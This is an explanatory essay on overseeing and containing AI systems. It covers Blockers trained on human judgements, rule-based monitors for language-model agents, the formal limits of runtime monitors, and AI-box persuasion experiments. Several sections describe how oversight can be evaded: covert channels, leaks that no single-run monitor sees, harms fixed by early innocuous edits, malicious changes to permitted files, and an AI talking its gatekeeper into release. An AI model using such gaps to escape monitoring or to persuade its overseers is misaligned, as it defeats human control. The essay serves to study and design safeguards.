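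Once the program had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with a program this well trained, teaching this one simple rule with the same 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds. That is about 110 days of continuous watching, or 333 eight-hour working days.

Training a Blocker takes longer when the AI rarely attempts anything catastrophic, because the Blocker learns to recognize catastrophes from examples, and a person has to watch everything else the AI does to find them. If an AI becomes ten times less likely to attempt a catastrophic action, training its Blocker takes ten times as long. This is a problem because people want to deploy AIs that seldom go wrong.

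Judging a command on a server also takes longer than judging a frame of Pong. Suppose an engineer needs 20 seconds per command, and one command in 100,000 is catastrophic.

| Case | t | ρ | N | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, beginner | 0.8 s | 166 | 120 | 4.4 hours |
| Pong, trained program | 0.8 s | 100,000 | 120 | about 110 days |
| Server commands (invented figures) | 20 s | 100,000 | 120 | 7.6 years |

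These totals are for building an automatic overseer from nothing. Watching one repair of 36 commands takes the engineer only 12 minutes, so a company that runs one such job a week hardly needs a Blocker. Some kind of automation becomes necessary when a company runs thousands a day.

People can't judge an observation in much less than a tenth of a second, so any large saving in human time has to come from ρ or N. One way to lower ρ is to seek out danger deliberately. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) sometimes started their simulated robots next to the obstacle, and withheld the penalties during human oversight so that the robots would not learn to avoid it. Three to five hours of human time were then enough. This works well with a simulated obstacle, but a company would be less willing to steer an AI towards its real invoices repeatedly.

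Another way to save human time is to let the person rest while the AI is in familiar, harmless situations, but a program must then decide when to call the person back. Saunders and colleagues point out that this program must never miss a new kind of catastrophe, the same requirement that made the Blocker take so much human time.

### Harms that are settled many steps earlier

All three Atari experiments used catastrophes that the overseer could prevent at the last moment, which Saunders and colleagues call "locally avoidable". In Pong, the paddle can move up just before it enters the forbidden zone, so the overseer only has to notice that it is about to enter, and needs no skill at the game. But it is often too late to prevent the loss of a point when the ball is about to pass the paddle, because the decisive mistake came hundreds of frames earlier. The overseer would have to understand the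 game well enough to recognise that mistake when it happened.

Xu and colleagues built a simple test of this difference. A puck has to reach a target without touching a barrier, and its top speed is 0.025 units per step. In one version, the puck can change its speed by 0.025 per step, so it can always stop in one step. In the other, it can change its speed by only 0.002 per step, so stopping from top speed takes 13 steps. An overseer who looks one step ahead can prevent every collision in the first version, but in the second the overseer may not see the danger until a collision is certain.

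Their experiments supported this. A Blocker like the one Saunders and colleagues used protected the puck that could stop at once, but did not reliably protect the one that was slower to stop. Xu and colleagues therefore gave their overseer a model of the world, a network that predicts what each action will lead to. Before every action, the overseer uses the model to simulate the next several steps. If it predicts a catastrophe, it takes over and steers the AI away early. This brought collisions close to zero in both versions. But the overseer must look far enough ahead, and someone must know the task well enough to decide how far that is.

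A model of the world can also reduce the human labour. In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) used one to plan moves in two small grid worlds, and trained a blocker on the human's decisions about those moves. After 1,000 steps of human oversight, this blocker agreed with the human 89 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for one trained without the model. Catastrophes during learning fell from 54 to 7 in one grid world and from 157 to 22 in the other. Some of this drop came from the planning itself, because programs that planned with a model had fewer catastrophes even without a blocker.

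In the repair job, a command that deletes the invoices is locally avoidable because the overseer can refuse it. But if the AI changes a rounding rule on the 3rd of the month, and a scheduled program sends out several thousand wrong bills on the 30th, the AI proposes no action on the 30th for the overseer to block. The overseer could have prevented the bills only by blocking the command on the 3rd, which changed one line in a settings file. To foresee the harm, it would have needed a model of the company's billing, its customers and their complaints. That would be much harder to build than a model of a game, which can supply millions of frames to learn from, and every mistake in the model would carry over into the overseer's predictions.

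### Rules for language-model agents

A Blocker for a video game has to predict from the image what will happen next. Language-model agents' actions are easier to interpret because they often take the form of tool calls, which are structured requests that name a tool and give its inputs, such as a request to cancel a particular booking. A program can check such a request against a written rule, so nobody has to collect 120 examples of catastrophes first. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) describes a large and growing body of work on monitors that block a proposed action, rewrite it, or refer it to someone else before it runs. Rewriting corresponds to the substitute action a* in the older loop. These monitors can enforce many important rules, but not every kind.

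Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, credit earlier systems, including AgentSpec (2025), with showing that such checks are feasible. They measured how the checks affect the agent's work. Their agent handled customer requests for a simulated airline, using tools that carried out any properly formed command, even one that broke the airline's policy. In 78 per cent of the failures, the booking data ended up wrong and no tool reported an error.

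Reddy and colleagues added four rules, each a short program that reads the database and the proposed request. The rules covered cancellations, baggage, the number of passengers, and changes to records that the agent had not read. If a rule rejected a request, the tool did not run, and the agent received the reason and could try something else. With GPT-4o mini, a small, older OpenAI model, the agent's success rate rose from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent over 250 runs. A repeat with 750 new runs gave nearly the same gain. The share of tasks the agent completed in all five attempts rose from 8 to 26 per cent.

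Blocking actions made the agent more successful here because the blocked action was often the one that would have ruined the task. The benefit disappeared in a simulated shop whose tools already refused forbidden requests. The rules also varied in quality. All 161 of the cancellation rule's blocks were correct, but only 2 of the baggage rule's 42 were. A simple, predictable rule can still be wrong, so someone has to check what it blocks.

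The airline rules also let a request through if a rule crashed. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the opposite, fail-safe defaults, under which access requires explicit permission. A mistake in the mechanism then tends to cause a refusal, which people soon notice, while a mistake that allows too much may go unnoticed for a long time. Letting requests through after a crash is defensible for a booking assistant, where a needless refusal annoys a customer, but it would be a poor choice for an AI that might do serious harm.

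Some rules depend on what the AI did earlier. In the repair job, the AI may send a log file to an outside supplier unless it has copied customer data into the file. The *Soteria* system (2026) records each completed action, provisionally adds the proposed one, and checks the whole sequence before the proposed action runs. The monitor in *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) instead reads the AI's entire plan before the first step and applies nine rules, one of which concerns steps that nobody can undo. This gives an overseer some chance of preventing harms that early steps would make unavoidable, provided that the AI states its plan and keeps to it.

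Commands on a real server are harder to judge than tool calls, because one short command can start a script that does almost anything. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs each command in a disposable copy of the system and observes its effects. If the rules allow those effects, Tether applies them to the real system. Otherwise, it discards them. In tests on recorded agent runs, it blocked all 344 harmful runs within its scope and wrongly blocked 4.7 per cent of the ordinary ones. A language model monitoring the same runs caught 91.6 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly blocked 9.7 per cent of the ordinary ones. The comparison favours Tether, because the researchers had selected runs whose actions Tether could interpret.

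Even a false alarm rate of 4.7 per cent is a problem when harmful tasks are rare. If one task in a thousand is harmful, the monitor stops that one and about 47 harmless ones, so nearly all the alarms an engineer reviews will be false.

Blocking unsafe actions also doesn't ensure that an agent completes its task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, cites results in which monitors intercepted up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, yet agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. After a block, the agents often tried another unsafe action. Reddy and colleagues saw a milder version in one airline task, where the same rule kept blocking the agent and it never found a permitted solution.

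A monitor also depends on facts that it can't check. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) gives an example in which an agent may send one report, once, to Alice. The monitor checks that the report has been through an approved step that removes private fields, that the address comes from the company directory, and that the agent hasn't already used its one attempt. The paper includes a mathematical proof that the core of the monitor applies its rules correctly. But if the directory lists the wrong address for Alice, the monitor will still approve the report, and it will go to the wrong person. The monitor also can't enforce a rule that the company forgot to write.

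Even a complete set of rules about files, addresses and permissions does not cover harm caused by the content of a permitted change. Sistla and colleagues acknowledge that Tether cannot detect a malicious edit to a file that the agent is allowed to change. This is the central risk in the repair job, because the AI has to edit the billing code. Someone, or some other program, still has to read and test the new version to check whether it charges customers correctly.

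## Is boxing a subset of containment, and is an overseer a kind of box?

Boxing is a subset of containment if containment means every measure outside the AI that limits what it can affect. By that definition, an overseer is also a form of containment, but it isn't a kind of box, because a box takes away the AI's means of acting, while an overseer leaves them in place and judges each use. A box and an overseer can still operate at the same point, as they do when the engineer in version A of the repair job reads the patch.

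Other authors draw the lines elsewhere, and the answer changes with them.

### How the answer depends on the definition

The LessWrong entry on boxing, which the Alignment Forum also carries, uses "boxing" and "containment" to mean isolating the AI except for a line of communication to a human. *On Controllability of AI* likewise uses "boxing" for containing an AI in an isolated environment. *Stovepiping and Malicious Software* (2018), a review of work on AGI containment, also equates the two terms but defines them more broadly, as anything meant to "prevent, detect, or otherwise control" what passes between an AGI and people. An overseer that blocks commands would probably count as a box under this broader definition, but it would not under LessWrong's, because the AI in version B works on a live server and is hardly isolated.

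*The AGI Containment Problem* treats containment as broader than isolation, since closing unintended channels is only one of its six requirements for a container. Another is a set of checks that run while the AI works and shut it down if something is wrong, which is part of what an overseer does. The developers set limits on whom the AI may communicate with and how, and the container enforces them. A human overseer usually does both, deciding case by case what is acceptable and blocking the rest.

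In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines boxing by its result, as putting the system in an environment in which "it is unable to cause harm". Taken literally, this would include a perfect overseer, since an AI can't cause harm if the overseer refuses every harmful action. But it would then include nearly any external safeguard that worked, so Bostrom probably had something narrower in mind. Tripwires, another of Bostrom's four types of capability control, react to "containment failure", so containment in that passage is roughly what a box provides, and the tripwire is separate from it. *The AGI Containment Problem*, by contrast, puts the tripwire inside the container.

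In an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says that an AI's options depend on its capabilities and its environment. The environment includes both processes that notice and respond to bad behaviour and more static protections. In a prison, for example, the guards provide oversight and the bars do not. Guards and bars are both part of the environment, so neither is a kind of the other. A guard has to recognise a bad action while it is happening, whereas the designer of the bars has to anticipate and block every bad action, which Carlsmith considers substantially harder, though bars don't need anyone to be paying attention.

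Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, found that writers on management and on AI often fail to distinguish "oversight" from "control". They propose that control should mean operational measures that act beforehand or in real time, mainly to prevent failures, and that oversight should mean either governance from above or review after the event. These definitions fit the overseer in version B badly. They allow for "active oversight", in which a person monitors a system as it runs, but if that person intervenes to prevent something, the intervention is control. A box is also control, because somebody sets it up before the run. By these definitions, a box and an overseer that blocks actions have more in common with each other than either has with an audit.

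Their example is an automated factory line with a human inspector at the end who corrects its faults. A manager can describe the line and the inspector as two systems or as one system with a person in it. In Version A, the engineer can likewise be part of the box or an overseer outside it, depending on where one draws the boundary. Manheim and Homewood call this a management decision with practical consequences. In the repair job, it might determine whether the company tests the isolated machine by itself or together with the engineer.

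| Source | Is boxing part of containment? | Is an overseer a kind of box? |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | They are the same thing | No |
| *Stovepiping and Malicious Software* | They are the same thing | Probably |
| *The AGI Containment Problem* | Yes, isolation is one requirement among several | No, but a container includes automatic checks |
| Bostrom | Roughly the same thing, and part of capability control | Only on a literal reading |
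| Carlsmith | Yes, if containment means control of the environment | No, both are parts of the environment |
| Manheim and Homewood | They don't discuss it, but a box would be control | No, but blocking an action is control too |

Whether an overseer could do everything a box does depends on which rules each can enforce, not on how the two are defined. Computer scientists have worked out in some detail which rules overseers can enforce.

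### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider studied the class of mechanisms, usually called monitors, that watch a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule. The class includes reference monitors, which are overseers under another name, and firewalls, which writers on AI containment count among the light measures for building a box. So some of what people call a box is a monitor in this sense.

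In Schneider's account, a run is a sequence of steps, and a program corresponds to the set S of all the runs it could produce. A security policy P is a yes-or-no test on that whole set, and P(S) is true when the program satisfies the policy. The definition is deliberately broad. A policy may require every run to avoid something, but it may also compare runs with one another.

A monitor knows much less than such a policy may require. It sees one run, and only as much of it as has happened so far. Schneider draws three consequences:

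1. The monitor has to judge each run by itself. The policy must therefore come down to a test p on single runs, so that P(S) is true exactly when p(σ) is true for every run σ in S.
2. The monitor can't count on later steps to put things right, because the program might end before it reaches them. If p fails for the run so far, it must also fail for every continuation.
3. The monitor has to reject a bad run at some point. If p fails for a run, it must already fail for some finite beginning of that run.

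A policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property, meaning that any violation is evident within a finite part of a single run and cannot be undone by anything that happens later. Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties.

"Never delete an invoice" is a safety property, since a monitor can see the violation as soon as an invoice is deleted. "Every customer who pays eventually receives the service" is not a safety property, because however long a customer has waited, the service might still come at the next step. Schneider uses a similar case from electronic commerce. A monitor can forbid a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except deliver, but it can't make the seller deliver, because the seller can stop.

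This limit comes from what the monitor can observe, so a faster computer or a cleverer monitor doesn't remove it. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) reports a proof of a separate limit, which is that no program can decide in every case whether running another program will harm people. The theorem also works in one direction only, since a monitor can't enforce some safety properties either, because of limits on what it can stop.

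### No sending after reading

Schneider's simplest example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor that enforces this rule has two states, "no file read" and "file read". It starts in "no file read", where the program may do anything, including send messages. When the program reads a file, the monitor moves permanently to "file read", where the program may do anything except send messages. If the program tries to send one, the monitor stops it.

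Suppose the AI in the repair job sends a question to an outside supplier, opens the invoices, does some calculations, and then tries to message the supplier again. The monitor allows the first three steps and stops the run at the fourth. It only has to store whether the AI has read a file, so people could test it completely. When two monitors of this type run together, the AI has to satisfy both rules, so a company can write its policy as a collection of small rules, each with its own monitor.

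But the rule is only as good as its definitions of "read" and "send". Schneider warns that a program may have many ways of sending messages, some "buried deep within the bowels of the target", and that somebody has to identify them all. The rule would miss a covert channel, which is a way of sending that nobody has listed.

### A leak that no single run reveals

Even with a complete list, a monitor can't recognise some leaks. An information-flow policy restricts what outsiders can infer from a program's behaviour. A monitor can't enforce such a policy because it fails Schneider's first condition. Whether an output reveals anything about a secret depends on what the program would have output if the secret had been different.

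Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, illustrate this with a single secret bit, h. Suppose h is 1 if a certain customer is behind on payments and 0 if not. Two programs can read h, and each shows outsiders one digit. The "mixed" program shows 0, 1 or the value of h, and the choice among the three is arbitrary. The "leaky" program always shows h.

| Secret h | Digit shown | Can the mixed program do this? | Can the leaky program do this? |
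|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | No |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

Suppose the policy is that the digits a program might show must not depend on the secret. The mixed program satisfies it, since both digits are possible whatever h is. The leaky program breaks it, and anyone who knows how the program works learns h from one digit. Yet every run of the leaky program is also a possible run of the mixed program, so a monitor that has to let the mixed program run freely must let the leaky one run too. This holds even if the monitor can see h, because showing a 0 when the secret is 0 is an acceptable run of the mixed program. The leaky program breaks the policy because two rows of the table never occur, and a monitor that watches one run at a time can't see that they are missing.

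Clarkson and Schneider call policies on whole sets of runs hyperproperties. None of the information-flow policies they examined could be expressed as a test on single runs. They believe this is not a coincidence, but point out that there is no universally accepted definition of information flow from which to prove it.

The policy in the example is also weaker than it may seem, because it covers only which digits are possible, not how likely they are. If the mixed program chooses its three options equally often, the digit it shows matches the secret two times in three. When both values of h are equally likely beforehand, each digit reveals only about 0.08 bits, but someone who watched 25 runs with the same secret and guessed the more frequent digit would be right about 96 per cent of the time. A program that ignored h and flipped a fair coin would reveal nothing about h over any number of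 runs.

### What a stricter rule costs

A monitor can prevent the leak if it enforces a stricter rule that is a safety property. "Show nothing after reading h" and "always show 0" would both work. Schneider notes that all monitors said to prevent information flow enforce a rule of this kind, which implies the absence of a leak but isn't equivalent to it. The stricter rule also stops harmless programs. A monitor that forbids output after reading h will stop the program that reads h, ignores it and flips a coin, even though that program leaks nothing.

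A rule of "no output after reading" would guarantee that the patch leaked no customer's data, but it would also rule out the patch, because the AI has to read the billing data to find the fault. The company could choose a milder rule, such as a limit on which files the patch may change and how long it may be. That would restrict how much data could leak, but it wouldn't prevent a leak.

Version A keeps the real invoices off the isolated machine, so the AI can't leak them and may write a patch of any length. This is an advantage of a box over an overseer on a live server, at least where invented data will do. But it doesn't protect other secrets, such as passwords somebody has left in the code.

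Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, describe the trade-off using two requirements. A monitor is sound if everything that outsiders can observe obeys the rule. It is transparent if it preserves the meaning of runs that already obeyed the rule. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a monitor that always produces the same output, or none, can satisfy any rule on single runs, though "often not in a useful manner". A perfectly sealed box would be sound in this sense but not transparent.

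### When a box and an overseer come to the same thing

None of these papers on monitors mentions AI boxing. The comparison below is an inference from their results, and the researchers might want to qualify it.

A box closes some of the channels through which an AI could affect or inform anything outside it. An overseer watches some of the AI's channels and decides what may pass through them. Any remaining channel is open and unwatched.

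A sealed box closes every channel, so B = C. An overseer that refuses every action lets nothing out through the channels it sees, just as if they were closed. For the outside world, this overseer is therefore equivalent to a sealed box, provided that it sees every channel (V = C). If it misses even one, the equivalence fails, because its refusals don't affect that channel.

For an overseer to restrict an AI at all reliably, every channel must be either closed or watched:

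B ∪ V = C

An overseer can't bring this about by judging well. Somebody has to close the channels the overseer doesn't see, such as a second login in version B, and closing channels is boxing. The overseer also has to be out of the AI's reach, so a second barrier has to go around the overseer.

A box can also have a channel that nobody thought of, as Lampson's doubts about listing every channel suggest. But a barrier sometimes closes such a channel anyway, because thick walls and distance weaken many kinds of signal at once. An overseer can't close a channel this way, since it can only judge messages that reach it.

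A box also needs an overseer, unless it is completely sealed. A useful box has at least one opening, and something has to determine what may pass through it, such as an engineer reading a patch, a firewall with a list of addresses, or a program that lets out one digit a day. Any automatic check of this sort that can block what it rejects fits Schneider's definition of a monitor.

Even the walls inside a computer work by checking, so each one is a very simple overseer that makes the same decision repeatedly. A processor with memory protection compares the addresses a program uses with fixed limits and intervenes when the program goes outside them. Schneider describes this as a monitor whose rule is so simple that hardware can handle nearly all of the cases. An older software technique, sandboxing, gets the same result by adding the checks to the program before it runs.

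Even an overseer that sees every channel differs from a sealed box. The two are equivalent only in their effects on the outside, and an AI in a sealed box can do what it likes within its own machine. An overseer also answers the AI, which can learn something about the rule from each refusal, while a sealed box gives no reply. And an overseer that has refused everything may later accept something, without anyone having to rebuild anything. That flexibility is the main practical reason for having an overseer, but it also means that the restriction lasts only as long as the overseer keeps refusing.

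### Monitors that edit or delay

Schneider's monitor can only stop a program, whereas the overseer in Saunders and colleagues' Atari experiments replaced a bad move and let the game go on. Ligatti and colleagues examined whether the power to replace actions makes more rules enforceable by comparing four types of monitor. All four can stop the run. A truncation automaton can do nothing else, a suppression automaton can also drop single actions, an insertion automaton can also add actions, and an edit automaton can both drop and add them.

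The extra powers make no difference under two strict conditions: the program may do anything in any order, and the monitor has to pass each acceptable action before it looks at the next. All four types then enforce safety properties and nothing more. If a rule isn't a safety property, some run must break it at first and satisfy it later. If the monitor intervenes early, it changes a run that would have satisfied the rule. If it waits, the program may end while the rule is still broken.

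The extra powers do help once a monitor may change a run in ways that don't affect its meaning. In one of the paper's examples, users must log in with authentication, and an unauthenticated login followed by an authenticated one is equivalent to the authenticated login alone. If a program begins with an unauthenticated login, a monitor that can only stop the program or let it continue can't reliably choose correctly, because it can't predict whether an authenticated login will follow. A monitor that can drop actions removes the unauthenticated login and lets the program continue. This prevents the forbidden login in either case, and the run keeps its meaning if an authenticated login follows.

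Knowing in advance what a program can't do also makes more rules enforceable. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a rule that a program must close all its files and other resources before it exits. An open file violates this rule only until it is closed, so the rule is not a safety property. If somebody has already modified every program to close everything on exit, a monitor can safely let files stay open until then. A box might help an overseer similarly. If the machine is sure to return to a known state after every run, the overseer can let the AI temporarily break things that the overseer would have to protect on a live server.

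A monitor can enforce still more rules if it can delay actions. Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, discuss an idealised monitor that can hold back any action for as long as it likes. It makes the actions appear to the program to have happened, and releases them once the whole sequence is acceptable. Such a monitor can enforce all safety properties and many other rules. Roughly, these are rules under which a good run that never ends keeps returning to an acceptable state, while a bad one eventually stops doing so. In the repair job, "the billing service must always come back after it goes down" would be such a rule.

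Khoury and Hallé treat this as an upper limit because many actions can't be delayed. They quote Ligatti and colleagues' example of a monitor that can't pretend to have sent an email and then see how the program handles the reply, because no reply will come until the email is actually sent. Tether's disposable copies have the same limit, since they can show what a command does to a file but not what an outside supplier would do with a message.

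### Actions that an overseer can see but not stop

Time is the clearest example of something a monitor can observe but not control. Schneider considers the rule that nobody may have to wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property, since a violation is plain as soon as the time runs out. But no monitor can enforce it by stopping the program, because the clock keeps going. If the limit is set in program steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it, since a stopped program takes no more steps.

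In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), Basin, Jugé and colleagues built this distinction into the theory by dividing actions into those a monitor can prevent and those it can only observe. Two of their example rules look alike, but a monitor can enforce only the first. That rule forbids any login for three units of time after a failed attempt. The monitor can't prevent the failure or hurry the clock, but it can refuse every login until enough time has passed. The second rule requires every request to lead to a delivery within three units of time, unless the system stops. A tick of the clock breaks this rule, and the monitor can only observe the tick. Their general condition for enforceability is, roughly, that every violation must come from an action the monitor could have prevented.

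Khoury and Hallé distinguish four types of action, since some actions that a monitor can block are ones that it can't perform itself.

| What the monitor can do | Example |
|---|---|
| Block the action or perform it | Opening a file |
| Perform it but not block it | Adding a delay before a request |
| Block it but not perform it | Sending an email |
| Only observe it | A tick of the clock |

The distinction matters for delayed harms, such as wrong bills that go out on the 30th because the AI changed a rounding rule on the 3rd. An overseer that checks only the AI's commands can observe the billing run but can't control it. It therefore can't directly enforce the rule "no wrong bill goes out", even though everyone can recognise a violation, unless the company also gives it control of the billing program. In version A, nothing on the isolated machine can send a real bill, so the problem doesn't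 arise during the run but only when the engineer installs the patch.

### What a stopped run reveals

Outsiders may be able to see that an AI has been stopped. Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2022), in *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties*, point out that shutting a system down therefore can't guarantee privacy. For example, a program might read a secret bit h and then attempt a forbidden message only if h is 1. A monitor that enforces "no sending after reading" correctly stops the program before it sends anything, but anyone who can see whether the run finished now knows h.

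How much information a stop can reveal depends on what outsiders can see. In a repair of 36 commands, a stop could come at any command or not at all, so there are 37 possible outcomes, which can convey at most 5.2 bits. If outsiders learn only whether the run finished, the maximum is one bit. If they see nothing until a fixed time and then always receive something of the same form, the stop itself gives them no information. The box determines whether outsiders can see a stop, and the overseer's rule does not, so even a monitor that never makes a mistake needs a box to limit this information.

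When an output would break the rule, Coenen and colleagues' monitor corrects it instead of stopping the system, and stays in control from then on. This suits a service that has to keep running, but corrections that visibly depend on the secret will reveal it, just as a stop would.

### Comparing runs

A monitor that observes only one run has trouble with information flow, so an obvious remedy is to let it observe several. Coenen and colleagues studied two ways to do this. In the parallel arrangement, for which they built a working prototype, a fixed number of copies run side by side and the monitor observes all of them at every step. In the sequential arrangement, sessions follow one another with no limit on their number, as with a fitness tracker that uploads new data every day. They proved that the sequential problem is undecidable in general, meaning that no single method can handle every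 rule. They also found methods for simpler versions, such as guaranteeing only that the current session can end correctly.

A theorem from Clarkson and Schneider helps explain why parallel copies are easier. If a violation of a rule never involves more than k runs, one can treat k copies of the program as a single larger system. The rule then becomes an ordinary safety property of that system, which is the kind of rule Schneider's monitors handle.

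Two copies are enough for the secret bit. One runs with h = 0 and the other with h = 1, with everything else the same, including any random numbers. The monitor stops both if they are about to show different digits. The leaky program fails at once. The mixed program fails whenever its arbitrary choice is h, which seems right, because that is when it leaks information. A program that ignores h always passes.

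A company could try this in version A by setting up two isolated machines whose invented invoices differ in one customer's record, giving both copies of the AI the same random numbers, and comparing the patches. Any difference would show that the record had influenced the patch. The comparison is possible because runs in the container must be reproducible. An overseer in version B cannot make this comparison, because there is only one live server with one set of real customers, and each command changes it permanently.

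The comparison covers only the record that the company chose to vary. With 10,000 invoices, a patch might depend on one of the other 9,999 and still pass. The comparison can also raise false alarms, because an AI that sees a slightly different invoice may innocently name a variable differently or fix the fault in another place. An engineer would still have to read both patches to tell whether a difference was harmless.

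## Can the AI influence the person who watches it?

When a safeguard depends on an engineer reading a patch the AI wrote, the engineer is part of the security system. The best-known objection to boxing is that even if a company disconnects every cable and closes every covert channel, a clever enough AI might still get out by talking to whoever can release it. In the short dialogue that introduces Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment, one character says "Humans are not secure", and the other replies that a gatekeeper can always just say no.

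### The rules and the score

The experiment tests that reply. Under Yudkowsky's rules, only the gatekeeper can release the AI, and the gatekeeper may not consult friends. The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the agreed time is up, but only has to keep refusing, and may do so by any means, including being illogical or stepping out of character. The AI's player may lie but may not offer real money or make real threats. That player also decides the result of any test the gatekeeper runs within the game, so if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI's player can declare that the AI has supplied one. Neither player may reveal the conversation unless both agree.

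Yudkowsky wrote most of these rules after the second game. The first two games had only the secrecy rule and the two-hour minimum, though he says he followed the later protocol's rules for the AI in both. He won both games, and would have paid the gatekeeper $10 for losing the first and $20 for losing the second. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he describes three more games, which he played after people began offering stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped, because he disliked how he behaved when he started to lose.

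Others have played since. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, reports that Justin Corwin also persuaded gatekeepers to release him in many games, but not all. In 2013, Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reported winning one game as the gatekeeper and another as the AI. He had lost a game that January and lost two more that September. He thought a gatekeeper should win by default and regarded wins by the AI as the exception. SoundLogic, the gatekeeper who released him, no longer stood by the decision after thinking it over.

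*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a more recent game in which the gatekeeper had been certain of winning but gave in after about four hours. The two players lived together and had no money at stake.

### What the games can show

Yampolskiy called the experiments "unscientific and explicitly designed to show impossibility of confinement". The protocol partly supports this criticism, since it describes the game as a way to settle a disputed question, not as a fair contest. Whether the criticism matters depends on the question. One genuine counterexample, even without a control group, is enough to refute the claim that nobody who has firmly decided to refuse can be persuaded.

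The games are almost useless for estimating how often gatekeepers give in. Gatekeepers released the AI in three of five games, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 15 and 95 per cent. That range assumes the players were a random sample, but Yudkowsky had a policy of playing only against people who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine being persuaded. Unreported games also make the rate harder to estimate. One reader of *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* had won as gatekeeper and wondered how many others hadn't bothered to report such a predictable result.

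The secrecy rule makes the reported wins harder to believe. It is meant to stop onlookers from reading the winning argument, deciding that it would not have worked on them, and concluding that no argument would. But it also keeps outsiders from knowing whether a gatekeeper was persuaded or just agreed to say so, perhaps to draw attention to AI risk. One reader suggested that a trusted third party could read the conversation and report only whether an explanation like this applied. Tuxedage's win had a similar check, in which another person read the log and confirmed that the players had followed the rules.

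Gatekeepers in the game also know that there is no AI in the box. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* compares them with prison guards, who seldom choose to free anyone, even prisoners more intelligent than they are, and expresses doubt that Yudkowsky could talk his way out of a real prison in a few hours. This doubt is reasonable, but a real gatekeeper's task would be harder in other ways. The gatekeeper who lost pointed out that a player has to resist a human being for only two hours.

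The length of the job could matter a great deal. Suppose a serious, well-trained gatekeeper has a 1 per cent chance of giving in on any one day. If the days are independent, the chance of giving in at least once in 250 working days is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. The 1 per cent is invented, and a gatekeeper may well get better at refusing after months of doing it. Still, even if the critics are right that gatekeepers nearly always win a two-hour game, that might be little comfort to a company that plans to keep an AI boxed for years.

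*The AGI Containment Problem* cites the games to support its recommendation that nobody hold a two-way conversation with an untrusted AGI above some level of intelligence, and that people handle even its log files with great care above a higher level. The games can't show where those levels are, since a person played the AI in every game.

### Measured persuasion

More recent evidence comes from randomised experiments on how well AI systems persuade people. None involved a boxed AI, but they had large samples and published results, and several compared AI with human persuaders.

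*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) describes a quiz in which a persuader tried to influence people's answers, which affected how much they earned. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, was more persuasive than humans who were paid to succeed, whether it was being truthful or deceptive. People complied less over repeated interactions once the AI had proved unreliable. This might protect a gatekeeper from an AI that lies often, but not from one that is honest until it tells an important lie. A separate experiment in August 2025, reported in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), compared four models with human persuasion. On immigration, the models moved opinion by an average of 0.203 scale points, about 50% more than the 0.135 points in the human condition.

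Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against stronger opponents in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. After the debaters had a further eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI, the AI still moved opinion 4.1 points more than they did.

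The AI lost its advantage when the researchers made it write at the debaters' pace, about 50 words every minute and a half. Without that limit, it wrote nearly 300 words almost instantly. A box could impose the same limit on its text screen, which would leave the AI far more useful than cutting its output to a few bits. But the slowed AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion debater, and the people who played the AI in Yudkowsky's game also typed at human speed.

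A gatekeeper can't count on noticing when the AI is wrong. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) describes four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it and was allowed to lie. The AI could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and the truth had no consistent advantage.

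When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring about elections but less so about containment, because an overseer can release an AI in a moment. SoundLogic also had second thoughts, but only after the game had ended.

Most of this research measured opinions, but a gatekeeper who opens the box takes an action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to talk with an AI for about seven minutes. Those who discussed a real petition were more likely to sign it than those who discussed a neutral topic, by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, so a test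 of opinion change is a poor guide to whether an AI could get a gatekeeper to act.

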